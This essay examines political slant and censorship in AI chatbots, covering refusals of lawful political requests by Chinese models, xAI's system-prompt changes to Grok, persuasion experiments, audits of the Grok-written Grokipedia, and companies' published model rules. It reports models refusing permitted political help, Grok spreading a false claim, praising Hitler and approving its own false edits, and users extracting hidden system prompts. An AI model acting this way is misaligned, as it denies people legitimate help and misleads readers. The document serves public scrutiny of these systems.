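*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused questions about political figures more often when the figure was Chinese. It also warns that a model may refuse simply because it doesn't know who the person is.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed an experiment to rule out innocent explanations. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Some requests were for help organizing people and others only for help expressing an opinion, and some supported the government while others opposed it. Models from Chinese companies were much more likely to refuse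 a request when it was set in China.

The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organize people than requests to criticize the government, even when the people were organizing in the government's support. Political scientists had found the same priority among China's human censors, who often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring a crowd together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some plain criticism. They could tell criticism from organizing when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so the refusals probably don't come from confusion. They may come from caution at companies that risk more by answering too much than too little.

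Liu and colleagues compared how often four Chinese and four US models refused harmful requests, some political and some not. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points wider on the political requests, but randomly relabeling the models produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment therefore does not show that Chinese models refuse more political requests overall. The comparisons between versions of the same request are much better evidence, because each model serves as its own control.

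When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing. Researchers can find and count the social media posts that censors delete, but only the user who asked sees a model's refusal, and that user may not recognize a change of subject as a refusal. Copying a model also copies any restrictions in its weights. The difference between China and other places appeared in open-weight models too, which companies abroad can download and build into their own products, so these restrictions matter more as Chinese open-weight models spread.

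A model's home country doesn't determine every answer. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly, perhaps because so much of its training text came from the West.

US companies fine-tune models for their own political ends, or at least with political results. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users shared images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. No government had asked for this. Users noticed because a picture of a soldier is easy to check, but a similar change to the wording of an article about the war would have been much harder to see.

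### Grok's instructions in 2025

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to change a model's answers, and Grok is the best-documented case. In 2025 its operator, xAI, changed the chatbot's instructions repeatedly, and three of the changes became public scandals.

In February, users who looked at Grok's instructions found one to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, the company that makes Grok, and was then working for Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. The instruction excluded evidence on one side without specifying what Grok should say about either man, so a user who asked about misinformation would have received an answer with ordinary sources and no sign that others were off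 limits.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had often promoted, in reply to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Waight and colleagues write that xAI acknowledged the change had steered the chatbot "towards a specific political topic". The company never named the person, but it promised to publish its prompts, make it harder for one employee to change them, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

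In early July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. The company removed the line and deleted posts. On July 12 it apologized and blamed a different change, an update to the software around the model that had been live for 16 hours. It said the update had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was replying to, which led Grok to copy extremist users.

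This last explanation is believable, since a program that imitates hostile posts will produce hostile posts. But nobody outside xAI could examine the software, so it doesn't settle what the company intended. The explanations for February and May have the same weakness. All three may be true, but if a single employee could change a chatbot's politics for millions of people overnight, that is about as worrying as an order from the owner.

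These changes were easy to notice because they went badly, but Musk also asked for quieter ones. On July 10, when a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead, a favorite subject of Musk's. *The New York Times* documented this in September 2025, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) summarizes the *Times*'s finding as case-by-case manipulation of Grok's answers.

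The Times also asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions that the research organization NORC had written to measure bias. By July 11, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A Soviet encyclopedia editor could remove the article on Beria without changing the one on chemistry, but a sentence added to a system prompt can change answers on subjects its writer never considered.

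### Pressure from the US government

In the United States, officials have no general power to tell a company what its chatbot may say, and a law giving them that power would probably violate the First Amendment. But they can decide what the government buys, and they can investigate companies.

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not build in partisan judgments, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma to avoid. The order cites Gemini's pictures as evidence of the problem. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the rules, the company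 may have to pay the cost of shutting the system down.

On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. Companies must supply their acceptable use rules, documents describing the model, and a way for federal users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, including how a company trained and tested a model, but they are supposed to avoid demanding the weights.

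Supporters of the order say that a government may insist on accurate tools when it spends public money, and that private customers remain free to buy whatever they like. They also say the bias is real, citing Gemini and studies that find most models left of center. The disclosure rules would be useful under any president because they give a large customer some of the information that ordinary users lack.

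Critics reply that officials will decide what counts as neutral, and that the order is not neutral itself because it names only one side's dogma. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged the companies to resist it. Critics also doubt that the effect will stop at federal offices, because adjusting one model is cheaper than maintaining two. A company might make its chatbot more cautious about race or gender for everybody without being ordered to, much as Le Breton cut Diderot's articles.

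The order's principles are broad enough to cover both a demand for accuracy and a demand for flattery, so readers can't tell from its text which side is right.

State attorneys general have been more direct. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers deceptive, demanded internal records on how the companies had trained their models, and suggested that the companies might be breaking consumer protection law. The case for the letters is that companies advertise their chatbots as reliable, and a state can act when a product doesn't match its advertising. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which is hard to call false, and one of the chatbots had apparently declined to give a ranking. Even if Bailey's claims would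 have failed in court, the letters gave the companies a reason to change the answer.

Not all such letters concern politics. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for independent audits and a public way to report incidents. A demand for outside testing of a chatbot is much less open to abuse than a demand for a particular answer, because the government's opponents can also read the results.

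### Whether slanted answers change minds

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a deliberately slanted chatbot changes people's opinions. Fisher's team changed only the chatbot's hidden instructions, telling one version to respond as a radical left Democrat, another as a radical right Republican, and a third as a neutral citizen. The 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, discussed obscure political questions with one version and then divided a city's budget with its help. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when it ran against their own party. People who said they knew more about AI moved less.

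The effect may have been strong because the researchers chose topics that most people had no opinion about, such as a 1900 wildlife law. That makes the result more relevant to reference works, since people use them to look up things they don't know.

Opinions on presidential candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

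A chatbot can have some effect on voters' preferences without being told to persuade them. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the candidates' policies with ordinary models, which leaned toward the Democrats. After five exchanges, the Democratic lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The voters stated these preferences minutes after the conversation, so the effect on actual votes was presumably smaller.

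The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Fine-tuning a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The most persuasive versions worked by filling their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

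## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by a model

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025. Grok, the model whose instructions xAI changed so often that year, wrote the articles. Outsiders can only sample a chatbot's answers, but Grokipedia's articles are public and the same for every reader, so researchers could copy the whole site and compare it with Wikipedia.

Musk promised a "massive improvement over Wikipedia" and called the project a necessary step towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe, according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. At a conference in September 2025, he said Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page to fix it, Fortune (2025) reported. Many of the articles are labelled "Fact-checked by Grok", so the same model writes and fact-checks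 them.

### How articles get written and changed

xAI hasn't published the process by which Grok writes articles, but some of the articles contain clues. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that one of them still had part of the model's internal exchange with its search tools in the published text. Others blended people who share a name, such as a politician and a basketball player. Both suggest that Grok works from documents it fetches, and not only from what it absorbed in training.

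Readers can't edit articles directly, but registered users can highlight a passage and propose a change through a form. Grok decides whether to make the change and writes an explanation. A suggestion starts as "in review", moves to "approved" or "rejected", and becomes "implemented" if Grok makes the change. Each article has a public log of its suggestions and their status.

Grokipedia's log is less useful than a Wikipedia revision history because it records requests and decisions instead of successive versions of the page. At launch, articles that xAI had openly adapted from Wikipedia also listed the changes Grok had made, but the more heavily rewritten articles did not.

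In the first four weeks, 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits to Grokipedia, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026). They concentrated on Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin, and long-running controversies such as climate change, while Wikipedia's editors focused on recent deaths and new officeholders.

### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied 883,858 articles, 99.8% of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this study independently.

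Unlike Ruwiki, Grokipedia doesn't run on Wikipedia's software, so Triedman and Mantzarlis couldn't trace individual edits and instead measured how similar its articles were to Wikipedia's. They split each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Then they scored each passage's similarity to its nearest match in the Wikipedia article of the same title. Passages with the same meaning score close to 1.

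About 56% of the articles carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia, as Wikipedia's license requires. These articles scored 0.90 on average, and the rest scored 0.77. The notice isn't a reliable sign of copying, though. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station in India had no notice but reproduced Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

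xAI chose popular subjects first. The launch articles were equal to about 12% of English Wikipedia's total, but their Wikipedia counterparts drew 69% of its page views that month.

Grok was most likely to rewrite articles on politics and other disputed subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93.1% of the 2,056 Grokipedia articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics lacked the adaptation notice, compared with about 44% of all articles. Biographies and articles on history, religion and military subjects were also mostly rewritten, while those on biology, technology, sport and literature mostly kept the notice. Hadad and colleagues found that pages with many references, and pages where Wikipedia's editors repeatedly undid each other's work, were the most likely to change.

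The Wikipedia articles that volunteers rate most highly were among those Grok rewrote most heavily. This may only be because those articles tend to be long and full of references, but it still means Grok more often replaced text that many people had already argued over and checked.

Some of the changes are easy to see. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States began with a history that ran from partisan newspapers to the internet. The Grokipedia version began by defining the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets. Triedman and Mantzarlis chose this and a few other examples from the articles that differed most, and they caution that the sample is too small to show a general pattern. Their similarity score, however, would hardly register a small edit like the one in which Ruwiki's editors cut the reason for a man's sanctions from an otherwise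 intact sentence.

### Where the articles get their facts

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations against Wikipedia's own list of source ratings:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
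| The same, for articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The ninefold difference between 0.6% and 5.5% is partly a result of length. Grokipedia's articles have about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad source. The blacklisted share of all citations rose about fourfold but remained very small.

A more basic problem with using this list is that Wikipedia's editors wrote it. Musk complains that they rate sources unfairly, so an encyclopedia he built to escape their ratings was bound to do badly by them. In a Lawfare podcast, the researcher Renée DiResta described this disagreement about which sources are reputable as one of Musk's reasons for starting the site. The table shows that Grok departed from Wikipedia's standards, but other evidence is needed to show that Grok's standards were worse.

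Triedman and Mantzarlis also used a second set of scores, which other researchers had built by combining several expert ratings of news sites. Sites with very low scores made up 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share of Wikipedia's. The worst cases are hard to dismiss by arguing, as a defender of Musk might, that the experts share the politics of Wikipedia's editors. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count" conspiracy theory used InfoWars as a source without warning readers about the site.

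Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations on either site. Grokipedia also cites more academic sources, which make up 19 of its 100 most-cited websites, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

By contrast, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found fewer citations per word in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The study compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 pages that Wikipedia's editors had changed most often, which tend to cover the subjects people argue about most. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words and 21 references per thousand words, while Wikipedia's averaged 6,280 words and 35 references per thousand. Heavily edited Wikipedia articles already have many footnotes, which probably explains why Grokipedia had denser citations than Wikipedia in the other study but sparser ones in this one.

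The study also scored the news outlets that each article linked to, from left to right. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which summarizes the journal version, reports that Grokipedia and Wikipedia relied on left-of-center outlets to a similar degree overall. Grok had extensively rewritten about two thirds of the articles. Grokipedia's sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. (The early version of the paper named politics, history and religion.) The scores are based on American politics and rate whole outlets, so they can't show whether an article cited a right-wing newspaper for an opinion or for a football result.

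### Citations to Grok's own chats

At launch, Grokipedia's citations included 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, but only 445 links to Wikipedia and its sister sites, which supplied much of the text.

The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, cites one of these chats for a sentence near its start about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal and its effect on public trust. The chat begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok gave a long answer and ended by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative". The article included the claim without that warning.

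Wikipedians have long worried about "citogenesis", in which a journalist copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest that Grokipedia may have an automatic version of this. A user can prompt a model into making a claim, the chat becomes a web page, and the same model later cites the page. A footnote should lead readers to someone other than the author, but these footnotes lead back to Grok. The thousand links are a tiny share of the tens of millions of citations on the site, and the chat about Verhofstadt may well have been right about the scandal.

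### Political lean

Hadad and colleagues tested whether Grok had changed how articles describe relationships between people or organizations, such as one politician crediting or attacking another. They used software to extract these relationships from 395 widely read pages on US politics, world affairs and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias had much the same networks of relationships, and they portrayed more than three quarters of the people and groups in about the same way.

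The differences were larger in the openings, which are often all that people read. A language model marked sentences that praised the subject or emphasized controversy. Grokipedia had more praise and less emphasis on controversy for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, and more praise for the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

Vlahos and colleagues audited articles about politicians, and all four of their model judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grok, one of the judges, found the smallest gap but still rated its own work as less neutral. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from parties that support LGBT equality, with economic policy making the most difference. A party's ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

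Vlahos and colleagues took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia, which might have biased the result. When they removed the definition and repeated part of the test, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. But they didn't check the models' ratings against those of human readers.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) offers a different explanation of the lean. The study compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 US politicians, using a program that estimates from each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives or liberals. An article's lean was defined as the average conservative probability minus the average liberal probability. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, but for only 53% of Democrats.

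This looks like favoritism toward one party, but Koch and Posztos then brought in a separate measure of ideology. Political scientists score members of Congress from their votes, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). For the 1,022 politicians who had a score, the gap between Grokipedia's lean and Wikipedia's was about

0.067 + 0.227 × score.

The gap is zero for a politician who scores around −0.3, a fairly ordinary Democrat. Articles on politicians to the right of that point lean further right on Grokipedia, and articles on those to the left lean further left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

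They also tested whether Musk's allies got special treatment. The 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, and 31 Republicans in similar races without its money moved by 0.156, a difference well within chance. With so few races, though, the test could have missed an extra shift of up to half the usual size, and campaign spending is only a rough guide to whom Musk likes.

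The program's main weakness is that it can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. Both encyclopedias mention that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program's estimate that the author supports conservatives rose from almost zero to almost one. Some readers would take that phrase as approval, and others as a fact about DeWine.

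This may be why the two studies seem to disagree about liberal politicians. An article that dwells on a liberal politician's positions can read as more liberal even if it also gives more space to their controversies. By either study's account, Grokipedia ties a politician's portrayal to ideology more closely than Wikipedia does. xAI may not have intended this, and it is not what Musk promised.

### Errors, and what Wikipedia could learn

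The fact-checking site PolitiFact looked at passages where Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia and found that the new material often lacked support from its citations or introduced misleading opinions. Saeed and Razniewski rated 79.1% of what they checked in Grokipedia as true, 1.8% as false, and the rest as neither. Their own model-written encyclopedia did better, with 86.0% rated true and 0.8% false, but they had designed both that encyclopedia and the test.

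Bill Adair, the journalist who created PolitiFact, has two Grokipedia articles. One says he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, because Grok merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The other is about the right person, but Adair counted 32 errors in it, only seven of which were details that Grok seemed to have made up. The article is also 5,600 words long, eight times the length of the Wikipedia article, and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

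Still, Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors should study the site. Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and its articles often have context that Wikipedia's lack. They can also balance a Wikipedia article that is too kind or too harsh. Grokipedia also does well on some neglected subjects. Wikipedia covered the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in a single sentence listing films, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found Grokipedia's summary and table of roles more readable.

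DiResta had a similar reaction to her own biography, which she called "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane". Someone who looks up a stranger can't tell the good parts from the bad, and the whole article is labeled as checked by Grok.

### Grok as its own editor

Grokipedia began by taking suggestions from people, but in February 2026 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported in CJR that Grok was making more than three quarters of them. Many of Grok's suggestions seemed to come from daily news and trending topics on X.

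Grok accepted about two thirds of the edits it proposed itself, compared with 70% of those proposed by people. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her article, then rejected the edit, calling the incident a "minor interpersonal conflict". A Wikipedia editor might well have made the same decision.

The acceptance rates show that Grok rejects some of its own suggestions, but not that its review catches mistakes. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never appeared in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The US government had released a new batch the day before, and Musk's name was in it several times. A second editor might have checked the files, but a model that reviews its own false sentence with much the same information may well repeat the mistake.

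The system's great advantage was speed. The median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, while Wikipedia's editors needed months to settle the sentence on Zionism.

### The freeze and the unreliable log

In the summer of 2026, DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how the two worked out what had happened.

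They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an uncontroversial edit. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold shares to the public for the first time in June, and Grokipedia's article on the company didn't mention it. Several other suggestions made the same point, and all of them, including theirs, were still "in review". They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and made no decisions after that. Pages about politicians of both parties and a second-division football club showed the same pattern.

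There were 13,002 suggestions waiting. Vandalism and spam don't explain the halt, since 97% of all suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had approved about three quarters of those before the freeze. The researchers also checked for changes that might have bypassed the queue by comparing copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. None of the text had changed.

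xAI made no announcement, and a public feed of edits had already stopped working sometime between mid-January and early March. One frequent contributor wrote that a member of the xAI team had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give an update. A group of 13 people had submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions between them, more than two fifths of all those from humans, and the site gave them no sign that nobody was reading the new ones.

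The log of earlier decisions was also unreliable. The Tow Center had saved a copy of it during its study, and when DiResta and Robertson compared that copy with the live site, many suggestions that Grok had accepted now appeared as "rejected". They traced this to March 14, when xAI seems to have had much of the encyclopedia rewritten at once. Each suggestion was attached to a highlighted passage, and if the rewrite removed or altered that passage, the software marked the suggestion as rejected with the message "Highlighted section not found".

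In the first week, Grok approved ten suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes. This was probably a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything, since the false labels make the site look worse at accepting corrections than it was. But a reader who relied on the log would get the history wrong, and outsiders know the labels changed only because somebody kept an old copy, as with the Beria pages.

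The rewrite had little effect on the site's politics. Koch and Posztos repeated their measurements in November 2026 and found almost the same lean for the same politicians as in February. It did come with shorter articles. Those on the politicians that Vlahos and colleagues studied averaged about 15,500 words in the launch version and 6,500 in the version they collected in late March, so the early studies' findings on length may no longer hold.

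### The restart

Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September 2026, after a pause of more than five months. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported the restart in *Briefing* on October 2, along with a new, more colorful homepage.

Mantzarlis checked Grokipedia's articles on ten countries whose leadership had changed since April, and eight named the wrong head of government. The article on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia's editors had updated their article the day Burnham took over. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX mentioned the share sale near the top but described it further down as a future event.

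Mantzarlis picked countries where the freeze was most likely to have left mistakes, so eight out of ten isn't an error rate for the whole site. It does show that restarting the review of suggestions didn't bring the articles up to date. Grokipedia has grown from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than six million, and keeping them all current is a much larger job than writing them once.

### When other chatbots cite Grokipedia

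Similarweb, a web traffic analytics company, estimates that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and ranks it 11,022nd among websites worldwide. Grokipedia's own counter shows more than 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama alone. The two figures can't both be counts of human readers, and automated programs that collect web pages may account for much of the difference.

Many people get Grokipedia's text without visiting it. A March 2026 analysis by the search marketing company Ahrefs, cited by DiResta and Robertson, found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in the answers of AI products. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search, with fewer in Gemini, Copilot and Google's search summaries. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, roughly 70 times as many.

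Most people who ask a chatbot a question will not get an answer from Grokipedia. For those who do, a link to an encyclopedia looks like independent support, when the chatbot may be citing text that another company's model wrote. The chatbot can also repeat Grokipedia's errors and outdated information. Patrice Talon left office as president of Benin in May 2026, but the Grokipedia article still listed him as president in October. A chatbot that relied on that article over the summer would have given the wrong name, with a citation.

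## Publishing the rules and the record of changes

A revision history for a chatbot would need a dated entry for every change to its training text, fine-tuning, system prompt, filters and search software. No company that runs a popular chatbot publishes such a record. As of late 2026, the public can see parts of one, mainly rules for how a model should behave, some system prompts, and notes about some updates.

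Developers can publish a much fuller record. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, releases its OLMo models with their training text, fine-tuning examples and saved copies from different points in training. But few people use OLMo to look up facts, and a company that built a chatbot on it could still add a private system prompt.

### The written rules

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. Since February 2025 it has kept the text on GitHub, a site that stores every saved version of a file, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On October 29, 2026, the company rewrote the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to its *An updated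 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Because the old and new texts are both public, outsiders can check the company's account of its changes. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in a newsletter post, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI had described one group of deletions as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz found that the sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious were mostly gone, and objected that these were never matters of style. Wikipedia editors have the same argument when an edit labeled "copyedit" turns out to have removed a paragraph.

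Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), reads more like an essay. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and states that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. Rules make it easier to hold a company to its commitments, since a critic can point to the rule an answer broke.

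The two companies have similar rules for contested questions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Spec allows the model to take a side when a user asks it to, and otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively. The 2025 versions told it to describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". In its constitution, the company asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues or pretend that a question is open when the evidence is clear.

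This resembles Wikipedia's practice, and as on Wikipedia, the rules don't settle whether a particular question is contested, which is what the editors of the "Gaza genocide" article were arguing about. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic settle such cases mainly through fine-tuning examples and the scores they give those examples, and the public sees neither.

### Who can override the rules

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and nobody can override those in the top rank. Truthfulness and objectivity are lower-ranked defaults, which a user, or a company building a product on the model, can change with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change of factual stance visible. The change is visible to whoever gives the instruction, but people who use another company's app may not know that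 an instruction was given, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". A leaked system message could prove the company had broken this promise. The promise doesn't cover fine-tuning, which could slant answers just as well and would leave no text to leak.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also tells the model that adapting to a place must not override the more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". Mowshowitz found this part unchanged a year later. If a country required chatbots to describe a war in the government's terms, OpenAI could obey without breaking its own rules. The company promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but it doesn't say when or where it will publish them.

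### Whether models follow them

OpenAI admitted with both the 2025 and the 2026 versions of the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training can also teach behavior that nobody intended. A model that gives the right answers in training may have learned the wrong reason for them and may then answer new questions wrongly.

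In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible, along with its models' scores on each part. The scores rose over time, though OpenAI noted that a little of the rise comes from judging old models by newer rules. Because OpenAI wrote the rules, the tests and the report, the scores are weak evidence that the models comply, but anyone can now run the same tests.

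Published rules let critics distinguish answers that break the rules from answers that are just bad, or, as OpenAI puts it, bugs from features. But a company that admits its models don't always follow the rules can explain any breach as a bug. If a model gives a slanted answer about an election, users can't tell from the Spec whether the company intended it.

### Published prompts and release notes

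Anthropic has published dated system prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024, so readers can compare versions. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, and reporters spotted the line about politically incorrect claims there shortly before the "MechaHitler" posts.

These texts are incomplete. In 2025, users extracted the longer prompt that Claude was receiving and found instructions for tools such as web search that Anthropic's published version left out. Those instructions may matter most for a reference work, because they affect which sources the model looks for and how it uses them.

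OpenAI tends to describe its changes instead of publishing the prompt. In January 2026 it announced an update to the system prompt behind GPT-5.2's personality, saying the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but gave neither the old wording nor the new. Some of its notes are more useful. On February 4, 2026 it disclosed that on January 10, while reducing the time the model spends thinking, it had also reduced the "Extended" setting by accident. People who had chosen that setting had been getting less thinking time for more than three weeks.

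A model's name doesn't reliably show which model is answering. Software developers can request "chat-latest" instead of a date-stamped version of an OpenAI model and get whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched that name to a new model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI didn't explain in those entries how the new models differed.

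On October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT briefer and less flattering for Free and Go users and people who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old model until they hit their message limits, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that collects such notes. Two people using "GPT-6" that evening could therefore get answers from different models.

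Releasebot also records the day it first detected each notice. It detected the GPT-6 notice on October 29 but didn't detect the notice about the new Model Spec, which carries the same date, until November 6. OpenAI may have added that notice late, or Releasebot may have missed it. Readers can't tell which from the page, because a company can edit an ordinary web page at any time and put any date on it.

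Old versions also disappear. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it moved people's existing conversations to newer models. Someone who reopened an old chat could still read the answer, but a follow-up question went to a different model.

Most major developers also release new models with a system card, a long document of test results and known risks. The card describes the model at release, so it does little to explain why an answer changed six months later.

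### What stays private, and why

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants and not how the company produces it. The public doesn't see the training documents, the example conversations used in fine-tuning, the instructions to the people who score answers, the phrases that trigger a filter, or the rules for ranking search results.

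Companies have some good reasons for keeping some training details private. Fine-tuning examples can include users' private conversations. A published list of filtered phrases would help someone who wants bomb-making instructions get around the filter. Much of the training text belongs to other people. A rival could also copy a training recipe that cost a great deal to develop.

Other cases are harder to judge. Some of OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the company shows users at most a summary. It says the reasoning may contain material that breaks its rules and that showing it would help competitors. Both reasons are plausible. But researchers learned what DeepSeek omits from its answers on Chinese politics by reading the reasoning it displays, and hiding the reasoning prevents that check.

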